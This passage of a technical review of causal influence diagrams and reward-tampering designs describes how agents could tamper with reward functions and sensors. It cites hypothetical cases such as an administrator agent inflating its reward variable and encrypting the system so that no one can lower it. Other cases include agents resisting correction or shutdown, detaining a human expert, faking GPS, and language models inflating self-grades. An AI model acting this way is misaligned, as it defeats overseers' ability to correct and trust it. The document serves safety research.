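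Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and the utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, the position of the second dial matters, and there is an instrumental control incentive on it. If the agent has set the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut wherever the second dial is set, and there is no such incentive.

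To handle this, Carey picks one decision and fills in the others with the rules that some policy prescribes for them. The result is an ordinary model with a single decision, in which the incentive is either present or absent. Repeating this for different policies gives four kinds of incentive at the chosen decision:

- A-pre-optimal: the incentive is present for all policies.
- A-optimal: it is present for all optimal policies.
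- E-optimal: it is present for at least one optimal policy.
- E-pre-optimal: it is present for at least one policy of any quality.

Each kind of incentive implies the one below it. On the second dial, the incentive is A-optimal because every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9. It isn't A-pre-optimal, because some bad policies set the first dial to another number. The two optimal kinds describe a fully trained agent, while the pre-optimal kinds also cover an agent that is still making mistakes.

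Ruling out the E-pre-optimal kind is enough to rule out all four. Carey shows that the single-decision test does this if the analyst treats every other decision as a chance node. A policy for another decision maps what the agent observes, plus some randomness, to an action, and a chance node has a function of the same form. The path test covers every function a chance node could have, so it covers every policy the agent could follow for its other decisions. The same substitution works for response incentives and impact incentives.

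An analyst therefore runs the check once for each decision. Fox and colleagues listed incentives in diagrams with several decisions as future work for PyCID, but the existing function is enough to rule incentives out if the user names only one node as the decision each time.

The extra decisions can bring back a path that the builder had removed. Suppose the agent with the flow meter acts in the morning and again in the evening, when its only choice is whether to repair. It remembers what it did in the morning, and at midday it sees the original sensor's reading. The reward depends on the flow meter at the end of the day. No path runs from the evening decision through the original sensor to the reward, because the evening action comes too late to affect the midday reading. But such a path now runs from the morning decision. The morning action affects the sensor's condition, which affects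 the midday reading, which affects the evening action, which affects the pipe and, through it, the flow meter and the reward.

With the earlier costs and a flow meter that always works, this incentive exists. The best plan is to repair in the morning and again in the evening if the sensor still reports a leak, for an expected utility of 0.66. If the agent still made the morning repair but only the sensor took its masked value, the agent would never see a failed repair, and its expected utility would fall to 0.6. So the agent has a reason to keep the sensor working. A builder who wants no path can show the agent the flow meter's midday reading instead of the original sensor's. The original sensor is then clear for both decisions, and the agent's expected utility is still 0.66.

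A builder therefore wants to know which arrows into later decisions can be removed without making the agent worse at its job. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) answer this for a large class of diagrams. The procedure deletes nonrequisite observations, as in the minimal reduction, but at every decision. Removing one observation can make another removable, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes, and the order of removal doesn't affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) proved that the removed observations have no value in any model with the graph. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt prove the converse, that every remaining observation of a chance variable has positive value in some model.

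The converse holds for soluble diagrams, where the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. This is always true of an agent that remembers all its past observations and actions. In the two-shift example, an agent that sees the flow meter's midday reading can still learn something from the original sensor's reading, which might correct an error in the flow meter. Hiding the original reading may therefore reduce the agent's performance.

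All of this concerns one agent's decisions. Carey warns that if another player observes the agent's policy and responds strategically, the two may influence each other through routes the single-agent graph doesn't show.

### What the check supplies to a guarantee

A safety argument for the leak agent could start from the premise that the supervisor's sensor is accurate unless the agent interferes with it. The agent would interfere on purpose only if it gained by doing so. It gains nothing through the sensor, so the supervisor can trust the reading. The path test supplies the claim that the agent gains nothing through the sensor, but not the claim that the trained agent acts only for gain as the diagram defines it.

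The premise about gain supports more than one part of a guaranteed-safe argument. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and handing over to a trusted backup if they appear. This monitoring relies on sensors and logs. If the system gained by altering them, the monitoring would be unreliable just when people needed it.

In the guaranteed-safe literature, Dalrymple and colleagues briefly propose requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the external world, citing Everitt and colleagues and van Merwijk and colleagues. They also say that such conditions bring their own difficulties. One appears in the leak example, where an agent that earns its reward by repairing a pipe must have a path through the pipe and so would fail this broad requirement. A requirement that covers only the measurement variables lets the agent do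 its job. None of the eight worked examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which range from translating code to stabilising the climate, uses an incentive condition.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The top grade goes to a proof that a failure has probability zero relative to the world model, if the proof is short enough for people to read and check. The path test qualifies if the failure is an incentive to control the sensor. Most of the work in a certificate would therefore go into showing that the diagram is right, and in particular that it leaves out no arrow that belongs there.

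For each missing arrow from X to Y, a verifier would have to show that changing X doesn't affect Y when Y's parents are held fixed. An effect that passes through something the diagram omits counts as an arrow. A hidden common cause, such as a power cut that disables both sensors, is harmless as long as the agent can't influence it, because the proof compares utilities separately for each draw of the random terms.

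In the design with the flow meter, thirteen pairs of variables have no arrow between them. The results above depend on ten absent arrows.

| Absent arrows | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|
| C → U, O → U | The reward program reads neither the original sensor's condition nor its reading. |
| C → K, O → K, C → R, O → R | The flow meter doesn't respond to the original sensor. |
| D → K, D → R | The agent can't affect the flow meter except through the water. |
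| S → K | Leaking water can't damage the flow meter. |
| C → S | Covering the original sensor has no effect on the pipe. |

The rows need different kinds of evidence. Reading the reward program is enough to establish the top row, but the row about the agent's access requires examining locks, networks and permissions. The row about leaking water is easy to overlook, and it matters because a broken meter reads "safe". If a flood could break the meter, the agent might do best by letting the pipe leak.

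Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that would help with this work. One is a sensor with a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Another is compositional verification, which splits a proof about a whole system into separate obligations for its components. Proving that a particular arrow is absent is a natural obligation of this kind.

Recent work on joining causal decision models could extend the check to larger systems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* joins two models at shared "bridge" variables, so any path from a decision in one model to a utility in the other has to cross the bridge. Each component's supplier could therefore report which of its inputs can affect which of its outputs, and the certifier could run the path test on those reports without seeing the full diagrams. The paper itself uses composition to find optimal decisions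 faster, and its examples come from economics.

In one of those examples, a consumer lives for two periods, and savings are the only link between them. If past consumption also creates a habit that lowers later enjoyment, savings are no longer the only link, and the bridge has to include past consumption too. The same applies when certifying a design. If two components share a power supply or a user account, the bridge has to include that shared item, or the combined check would miss a path that runs through it.

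Nobody appears to have certified a real AI system with a missing path. Everitt and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and Carey's thesis contains no experiments on actual AI systems. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses influence diagrams to prompt language-model agents, not to certify them.

The closest recent parallel is a formal argument about training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It requires the system's training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that the training objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior. The effects of a released prediction therefore never become a training signal. In a causal influence diagram, this requirement appears as a missing path from the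 released predictions to the quantity that training optimises.

Bengio and colleagues' safety claim depends on more than this condition. They also assume that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could start from. From these assumptions and others about how training proceeds, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They also add a guardrail that withholds an answer when its predicted harm is too high. The proof concerns a proposed design, and they give only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the stage that turns raw text into training data.

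## Redesigning the evaluator so that changing it gains nothing

In the leak example, the flow meter passed the path test because a locked cabinet kept the agent away from it. An agent that works on the same network as the program that scores it is harder to lock out. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most physical or cryptographic defences. They leave the evaluator within the agent's reach but change the agent's objective so that interfering gains it nothing. In the journal version, written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, they study when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues for the sake of its reward.

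The evaluator here is the reward function, a program that assigns each state of the world a number for the agent to maximise. The agent tampers with it by rewriting the program or its settings. Feeding the program false inputs, for instance by taping a picture over a camera, is a separate problem with a different solution.

### A grid with the reward function inside it

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds. It contains one diamond, three rocks and a goal area, and the user wants diamonds but no rocks in the goal area. The reward at step t is

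$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The parameters start at 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, which matches what the user wants. Each parameter has its own tile on the grid and flips between 1 and −1 whenever the agent stands on that tile.

If the agent leaves the tiles alone and brings the diamond to the goal area, it gets a reward of 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock tile and then brings the diamond and a rock, it gets 2 per step, although the user values the result at 0. The detour takes a few steps, so tampering gives more total reward in any episode that is long enough.

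To draw the diagram, we split the situation at step t into S_t, the positions of the agent, rocks and diamonds, and Θ_t, the two parameters. S_{t+1} depends on S_t and the action A_t, and Θ_{t+1} depends on Θ_t, S_t and A_t. The reward R_t depends on S_t and Θ_t, and the agent sees both before it acts. Three steps and the two actions between them are enough to show the problem.

The user hopes the agent will earn its reward along A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But the diagram also has paths through the evaluator, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on Θ₂. Everitt and Hutter conclude that standard reinforcement learning agents may have an incentive to tamper with the reward function. They say "may" because an agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

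An agent that has flipped the rock tile also gains from keeping the user away from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this to shutdown, because an agent that could collect the maximum reward at every future step does best by preventing anyone from turning it off or ending the tampering. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, an automated system administrator finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward. It raises the variable far above the normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system with its own key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

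The redesigns all keep the reward formula but change which parameters the agent uses to score a later state S_k when it chooses an action at step t.

| Design | Parameters that score S_k |
|---|---|
| Standard | Θ_k, those in force at step k |
| Current reward function | Θ_t, those in force when the agent chooses |
| Direct learning | Θ_*, those the user intends |
| Counterfactual | Θ̃, those the agent would have been given if it had followed a safe policy |

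### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose the agent scores every future state with Θ₁, the parameters in force at its first action. Rocks count as −1 even if the tiles change later, so a diamond and a rock in the goal area are worth 0 per step and a diamond alone is worth 1. Flipping the rock tile no longer helps. In the diagram for A₁, arrows from Θ₁ to R₂ and R₃ replace the arrows from Θ₂ to R₂ and from Θ₃ to R₃. The agent can't influence Θ₁ because it comes before the agent's first action. Everitt and Hutter call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

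The design needs query access, meaning the agent must be able to apply the reward function to states it has only imagined. This is usually feasible because the reward function is a program. A learned prediction of the reward is not a safe substitute. Many agents build such a prediction from the rewards they have received, and an agent that had wandered over the tiles a couple of times would correctly predict that flipping the rock tile raises its reward. The prediction can closely match the current reward function until the agent first receives a tampered reward.

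The agent uses new parameters at each step, so its goal can change partway through. If someone flips both tiles at step 10, an agent that has been collecting diamonds will start to collect rocks and push the diamond out. This behaviour is called time-inconsistent. The design has two forms, depending on whether the agent accounts for such changes in its goal when it plans.

### Planning for a change of goal

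An agent that is aware of its time-inconsistency knows that it will choose its later actions according to the later parameters. It therefore plans backwards, working out what it would do at the last step under each possible setting of the parameters, then at the step before, and so on, until it can compare its present options using its present parameters.

The second action now behaves like the action of another agent with a different objective, and the diagram contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The aware agent gains nothing by flipping the rock tile, and it loses if anyone else flips it, because its later self would then bring in rocks, which are worth −1 under its present parameters. So the agent has an incentive to control Θ₂ by keeping it as it is. In the grid, it would steer around the tiles and also gain by keeping the user off them.

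Everitt and Hutter describe a variant in which an expert, who gives the correct settings, and a fool, who approves of everything, both chase the agent to deliver their feedback. The aware agent runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it adopts the expert's settings and then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it then runs only from the expert.

An agent that habitually preserves its evaluator protects it from vandals and accidents, but also from a user trying to correct a mistake in it. As with the sensor in the leak example, the path test doesn't show whether the agent would change the evaluator or guard it.

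### Ignoring a change of goal

The unaware agent plans as though it will choose all its later actions using its current parameters. We need two diagrams to describe it, one of the world, where it chooses A₂ to maximize reward under Θ₂, and one of its planning, where it chooses A₂ to maximize reward under Θ₁. In the planning diagram, seeing Θ₂ doesn't help the agent choose A₂, so Θ₂ is a nonrequisite observation and we can delete its arrow into A₂. No path then leads from Θ₂ to a reward, so the agent has no incentive to change the evaluator or to protect it.

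In the grid, this agent neither seeks out the tiles nor avoids them. If its shortest route for delivering a diamond crossed both tiles, it would walk over them, flip both parameters, and end up delivering rocks. Everitt and Hutter suggest a negative reward for standing on the tiles, which would make the agent go around them. They leave open whether people can specify such penalties reliably in more complicated settings.

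The path missing from the planning diagram still exists in the world, so anyone certifying an unaware agent would need evidence about how the agent plans as well as about its surroundings. Training may make such an agent aware, since the aware agent's picture of the world is the accurate one. The choice of learning algorithm may also affect awareness. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, which tends to make the agent aware. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take whatever action currently looks best, which tends to make it unaware.

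*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter on agents that can modify themselves. Self-modification was harmless for an agent that judged the future by its current utility function, but dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent. An "ignorant" agent might modify itself because it was indifferent to doing so.

The unaware agent is weakly corrigible, in Everitt and Hutter's terms, because it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. It is not strongly corrigible, because it also has no incentive to keep the user able to make updates or to avoid steps that the user could not later undo. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop, and it can predict that the user will want only a million diamonds. Its present parameters reward every diamond, so it starts the process. After a million diamonds, the user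 changes the parameters and the agent accepts the change, but the process keeps running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a stricter standard, recursive corrigibility, which would cover such a process if it were itself an agent. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

### The arrows that have to be missing

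The unaware agent's planning diagram shows no incentive to change the reward function only if three further arrows are absent. The journal version states these conditions as assumptions that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based.

- **Private.** There is no arrow from Θ_k to the next state S_{k+1}, so nothing else in the world reacts to the agent's parameters. Suppose a gate in the grid opens only when the rock parameter is 1, and a second diamond lies behind it. The unaware agent would step on the rock tile, expecting to earn 2 per step from two diamonds. Once it had done so, the flipped parameter would also make it collect rocks. Outside the grid, the gate could be another agent that reads the first one's objective before agreeing to a contract.
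- **Uninformative.** There is no arrow to Θ_k from a useful fact that the agent cannot see. Suppose the user flips a tile on noticing a pit in one of the corridors. Seeing the tile now helps the agent choose a route, so we can no longer delete the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, and the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ returns. The agent gains by keeping the tile a clear signal about the pit, which could mean preventing the user from changing it for any other reason.
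- **State-based.** There is no arrow from Θ_k to the reward that the present parameters assign to step k. Suppose a designer tries to protect the evaluator by adding a bonus for every step on which the parameters keep their original values. That restores a direct path from Θ₂ to the reward, and the agent gains by blocking the user's corrections. A penalty for standing on the tiles doesn't have this effect, because the agent's position is part of S_k and a change made by the user costs the agent nothing.

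### Learning the intended reward directly

The reward function often comes from people's feedback, and the agent can influence those people. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that the user's preferences then lie on a path from the agent's behaviour to its reward. A helper system that advises the user on what feedback to give, or a tool for inspecting the network's internals, may improve the feedback but leaves the path in place.

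Everitt and Hutter's more radical proposal removes feedback from the reward. The agent scores every future state with Θ_*, the parameters the user intends, and treats feedback only as evidence about Θ_*. It never observes Θ_*, so it may not know how much reward it has earned even after the episode ends. Versions of this idea have several names, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

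No action can affect Θ_*, so it passes the path test. The feedback D_k depends on both Θ_* and the state, so the agent can affect its feedback by changing the state. But no arrow runs from the feedback to any reward. The feedback can affect reward only through the agent's later actions, as in A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

In a variant of the earlier example, the expert and the fool stand still and wait for the agent to visit them. Each of the user's two parameters is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expert reports them correctly, and the fool reports 1 for both. An agent that takes its feedback at face value will usually do best by asking the fool, because the expert approves of both rocks and diamonds only one time in four. A direct learner that understands the fool knows that the fool's answer doesn't depend on what the user wants, so it asks the expert.

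Everitt and Hutter calculate the values for a smaller version. The expert has told the agent that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. A search for a diamond succeeds one time in four, and a search for a rock always succeeds. Two searches for a diamond are worth 0.5 to every kind of agent. Asking the fool, who always recommends rocks, and then collecting a rock is worth 1 to a standard agent that follows the latest feedback, but 0 to the unaware, direct-learning and counterfactual agents.

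A direct learner can't plan to talk itself into an easier goal, because its updating follows the rules of probability. For any policy π and any candidate value θ,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid \text{states and feedback}) \,\big|\, \pi\big] = P(\Theta_* = \theta)$$

The agent expects its later belief, averaged over everything it might observe, to equal its current belief. So it cannot expect a visit to the fool to raise its confidence that the user wants rocks.

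The equation relies on the agent's account of how feedback comes about, which statisticians call the likelihood. The designer has to write the likelihood down, because inside the model the agent never observes Θ_* and so cannot learn it by comparing feedback with the truth. Suppose that in the smaller version the agent starts undecided, and the designer has mistakenly described the fool as just as reliable as the expert. The agent then expects the fool to say "diamonds" half the time. In fact the fool always says "rocks", so the agent hears "rocks" and becomes certain that the user wants rocks. If the user wanted diamonds, the agent is certain of the wrong goal and has no reason to listen to further feedback.

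Everitt and Hutter propose combining designs. The agent would learn the intended reward directly but be unaware of changes to its likelihood, so it would not resist a user who corrected the likelihood.

### Harm from gathering information

The path through feedback and the agent's later actions gives the agent a reason to make its feedback more informative. Everitt and Hutter distinguish this from a tampering incentive, though both meet the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Much of the resulting behaviour is welcome. For example, the agent would repair a broken communication line to the expert and hesitate to take a hard-to-reverse step while it might still learn that the user objects.

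But the most informative feedback may come from treating people badly. Take the smaller version again, with an undecided agent that has a hundred actions. If it collects only rocks, it earns 50 on average. If it knows what the user wants, each search is worth 1 when the answer is rocks and 0.25 when it is diamonds, or 0.625 on average. Asking the expert first leaves 99 searches, worth about 61.9. If the expert doesn't want to answer, the agent could spend eighteen more actions pestering or detaining the expert to get an answer. The remaining 81 searches would be worth about 50.6, which is still more than it earns by collecting only rocks.

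This calculation leaves out the expert's consent. An agent that already knew the user's intended reward penalised such treatment would avoid it. But an agent gathers information because it doesn't yet know the intended reward, and it may not have learned people's limits.

### The reward function the user would have given

The counterfactual design scores the actual states with the parameters that the agent would have received had it followed a safe policy from the start. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had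 nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but that message is not evidence about the goal.

A diagram of this objective has two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The two copies share their hidden causes, such as what the user wants. The reward at step k depends on the actual state S_k and on the hypothetical feedback. The agent's actual actions cannot affect the hypothetical feedback, and the actual feedback affects the reward only by informing the agent's later actions.

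Suppose the safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, where the agent can reach only the expert. The agent may explore the whole grid and hear both the expert and the fool, but it scores each plan using the feedback it would have received in the left half, which always comes from the expert. It therefore collects whatever the user wants. A designer can obtain a safe policy by training an agent in a simulation only until it is modestly competent.

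The counterfactual agent can interpret feedback more easily than the direct learner. Its hypothetical feedback comes from a safe policy, so it can take that feedback at face value, whereas the direct learner has to interpret feedback that may be corrupted. However, the counterfactual agent needs a model that can predict what would have happened under that policy, and these predictions are nested counterfactuals of a kind that some statisticians distrust.

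Armstrong and colleagues tested the design with Q-learning in a grid they designed. The agent must find out from its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Fetching money gives a reward of 10 if "banker" is right, and fetching a stethoscope gives 1 if "doctor" is right. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and weights the two careers equally until then. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table gives the rewards according to her answer.

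| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | walks to the mother to hear "banker", then fetches the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | avoids both parents and fetches the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

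The agent in the second row has learned that either parent would say "doctor", so it deliberately avoids getting an answer. While the question is undecided, the money counts for half its value, which is still more than the stethoscope is worth. These agents are tiny and know their situation well, so the experiment shows that the pathologies follow from the objective, but not how often larger systems would develop them.

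In the last row, the agent cannot shift the expected answer by choosing whom to ask, but it still does badly. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process unriggable and show that this requirement is too weak. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, a coin toss will decide which side it plays, and it will be rewarded for winning with that side. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues recommend the stronger requirement that facts about the environment, outside the agent's control, determine the reward function. Direct learning and the counterfactual design both meet it.

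Meeting this condition makes later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. The counterfactual design has a related problem. If the agent does something the safe policy would never do, such as starting the diamond-making process, the user may object loudly. But in the hypothetical world the process never started, so the user never objected. The agent therefore takes the real objection into account only as evidence of what the user would have said in that world.

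### A reward function that was wrong from the start

None of these designs helps if the original reward function is wrong and the agent cannot find out. If the designer had set both parameters to 1, both kinds of current-reward-function agent would bring rocks to the goal area without touching the tiles. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming, because the agent exploits the reward function without altering it. They cite a real case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled through the same targets for points, crashing into other boats, and did not finish the race. In the grid, the user could correct the unaware agent as soon as the rocks appeared, but the aware agent would resist correction. The direct learner would recover if its likelihood allowed for mistakes by the designer.

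Preferences that change over time cause another difficulty. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) classify the designs of Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna as evaluating everything by a person's initial preferences. They accept that this removes a direct incentive to influence the person, but find two ways harm can remain.

The first is lock-in. In one example, an AI system can show a user, Bob, content that turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy keeps showing him the content and draws him back in if he loses interest. Retraining the system now and then may not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same content.

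The system can also change preferences when it gains nothing from changing them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves this initial ambition would encourage Derek to become one. But in the example, being a poet makes Derek dislike it, and Derek is steadily unhappy from then on. The path test finds no incentive because no path runs from Derek's later preferences to the assistant's objective. The change is a side effect of a successful plan, like the power light going out when the leak agent masks the sensor. Carroll and colleagues define incentives more broadly, to include any case where every optimal policy changes the person's preferences compared with doing nothing. This definition is close to the impact incentive.

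The paper compares eight objectives, and all of them either encourage undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour. One scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have had without the system, which resembles the counterfactual design with inaction as the safe policy. It still pushes Derek into poetry, and it gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy program.

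Everitt and Hutter suggest running several of the designs together and letting them vote on or veto one another's plans. That could catch an error in one design's likelihood or safe policy, but not an error they all share. Some errors may also be impossible to detect. If nothing the agent could observe distinguishes the expert from the fool, it can't learn from more data which of them speaks for the user.

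## Redesigning rewards that depend on sensors and logs

An unaltered reward program can still reward the wrong thing if the agent alters the program's input. In the leak example, the program works as written, rewarding a reading of "safe" that the agent gets by masking the sensor. Everitt and Hutter call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

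### The delusion box

This form of the problem dates to 2011, when Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can send the box a small program that converts the true observation into the one the agent receives. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised learning agents would use it.

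A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent could at best earn 1 in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

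$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If r̄ is 0.5, this happens once the agent is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and exploring can make it as sure as it needs to be.

An agent whose goal depends only on its observations feeds itself the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal. An agent that earns utility by predicting its observations feeds itself something predictable. Of the four agents, only the one that seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible does not use the box all the time, because observations it wrote itself teach it little. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

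### A sensor that the agent can change

Everitt and Hutter put the sensor inside the diagram. The agent and the reward program no longer have access to the state S_t. Both receive an observation

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

and the reward depends on the observations. Θ^O_t, the observation function, describes how the features that matter to the task show up in the observation, and the agent's actions can change it. The diagram then has the path A₁ → Θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the observation function. In the leak example, the sensor's condition C plays the same part.

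Another version of the grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates this. The agent now sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and earns reward for the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Whenever it visits one special tile, a fake diamond appears somewhere in its view and stays at that spot in the view as the agent moves. Another tile adds fake rocks. Adding a fifth fake object removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move the real diamond.

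The remedy that worked for the reward function is hard to apply to sensors. An agent can run its present reward program on imagined states, but it can't simply apply its present camera to an imagined future, because a camera takes the physical world as its input.

The incentive also appears with language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which an agent with observation-based rewards does strictly better by manipulating the measurement than by doing the task. In its experiments, language models used the same self-evaluation procedure throughout and inflated their grades when the grades were tied to reward.

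### Where looking around ends and tampering begins

An agent can change its observations by turning its head or by taping a picture to its lens. Everitt and Hutter want to count the picture as tampering but not the turn of the head. They describe the relationship between a feature and an observation, loosely, as how the observation would change if the feature were changed just beforehand. Adding a diamond to a tile in the agent's field of view changes what it sees if the lens is clear, but not if a picture covers that tile. The agent tampers when it moves this relationship outside the range the designer intended.

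Simpler definitions of tampering misclassify some actions. If every change to a reading were tampering, repairing the pipe would be tampering. If we looked only at how the observation relates to the full state of the world, putting the picture in front of the camera wouldn't count, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. And if we allowed no variation in how task features appear in the observation, the agent would be tampering whenever it turned its head.

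The path test flags Θ^O whether the agent would turn the camera or cover it. An engineer could draw separate nodes for the camera's direction and the state of its lens, but both would still have a path to the reward. The arrows don't show which changes to the camera are acceptable, so someone has to specify that.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference without using an intended range. In its setting, an AI assistant shares a person's goals and can affect what the person sees. An action by the assistant interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation.

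This definition counts some helpful behaviour as interference. In one example, a person picks a version of a program from a list, and the assistant can see which versions are incompatible with the person's other software. The assistant can't send a message, so the best it can do is hide the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a definition that applies to the assistant's whole policy. Under the new definition, the assistant doesn't interfere, because a person who knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions learns from the shortened list which ones will work.

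### Shared and separate sensors

An agent that relies on the same sensor as its evaluator loses useful information if it corrupts that sensor. In the diagram, the observation affects reward directly and also informs the agent's next action, which affects later reward. Everitt and Hutter conclude that sharing a sensor somewhat reduces the incentive to tamper.

In the leak example, with masking at its original penalty of 0.1, suppose the sensor also shows which of two valves the agent should turn next, and turning the right one is worth v. An agent that repairs the pipe and leaves the sensor alone expects 0.6 + v. An agent that masks the sensor has to guess the valve, so it expects 0.9 + 0.5v. The agent therefore masks the sensor only if v is less than 0.6. If the valve has its own indicator, the agent expects 0.9 + v from masking, so it masks the sensor whatever the value of v.

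Ring and Orseau's agents differ in the same way. The reinforcement learning agent can use the delusion box to overwrite only the reward part of its observation, so it stays well informed about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so lose information about the world. If they also have to stay alive to collect utility, they need some of the information that the box would remove.

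*MONA* includes an experiment in which an agent on a grid earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 per step. A camera, which the agent doesn't need for navigation, monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so the designers expect the agent to put in only one. When the agent optimised over a long enough horizon, it pushed one block in front of the camera and then put both blocks in the hole. When it optimised only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, it put in one block and left the camera alone.

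Sharing a sensor is a weak safeguard because it depends on how much the agent still needs to know. The path test flags the sensor however much that is.

### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and Hutter's simplest remedy is a reward function that takes every past action and observation as input. This history shows which policy the agent has followed so far. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a designer can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, that policy is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. Visiting the tile with fake diamonds would end the reward.

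But a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly, without a reward. Everitt and Hutter accept that the practical aim is a reward function that detects when the task is finished and leaves the agent to find a good route. In the grid, the function could stop giving reward once the record of moves shows that the agent has stood on a picture tile. This would allow many routes, but it works only because the designer knows about both tiles. In the leak example, a designer could withhold reward for any reading taken after the agent masks the sensor, but would then have to anticipate every other way of covering it.

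The remedy also assumes that the record of actions is accurate and that the reward function stays in place. If the agent replaces the reward function, the old one no longer determines its reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with their protections for the reward function itself.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a different solution to the delusion box problem. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. Corrupting its observations makes the model less accurate, so the agent finds it harder to choose well.

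In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable is true or false and can change only once every four steps, at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable one step ahead, and it can overwrite its own observation of the variable. If it leaves the observation alone, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the observation, it can only guess, for an average of 0.5. If the utility instead compared the prediction with the observation, the agent could write its prediction into the observation and earn 1 every time.

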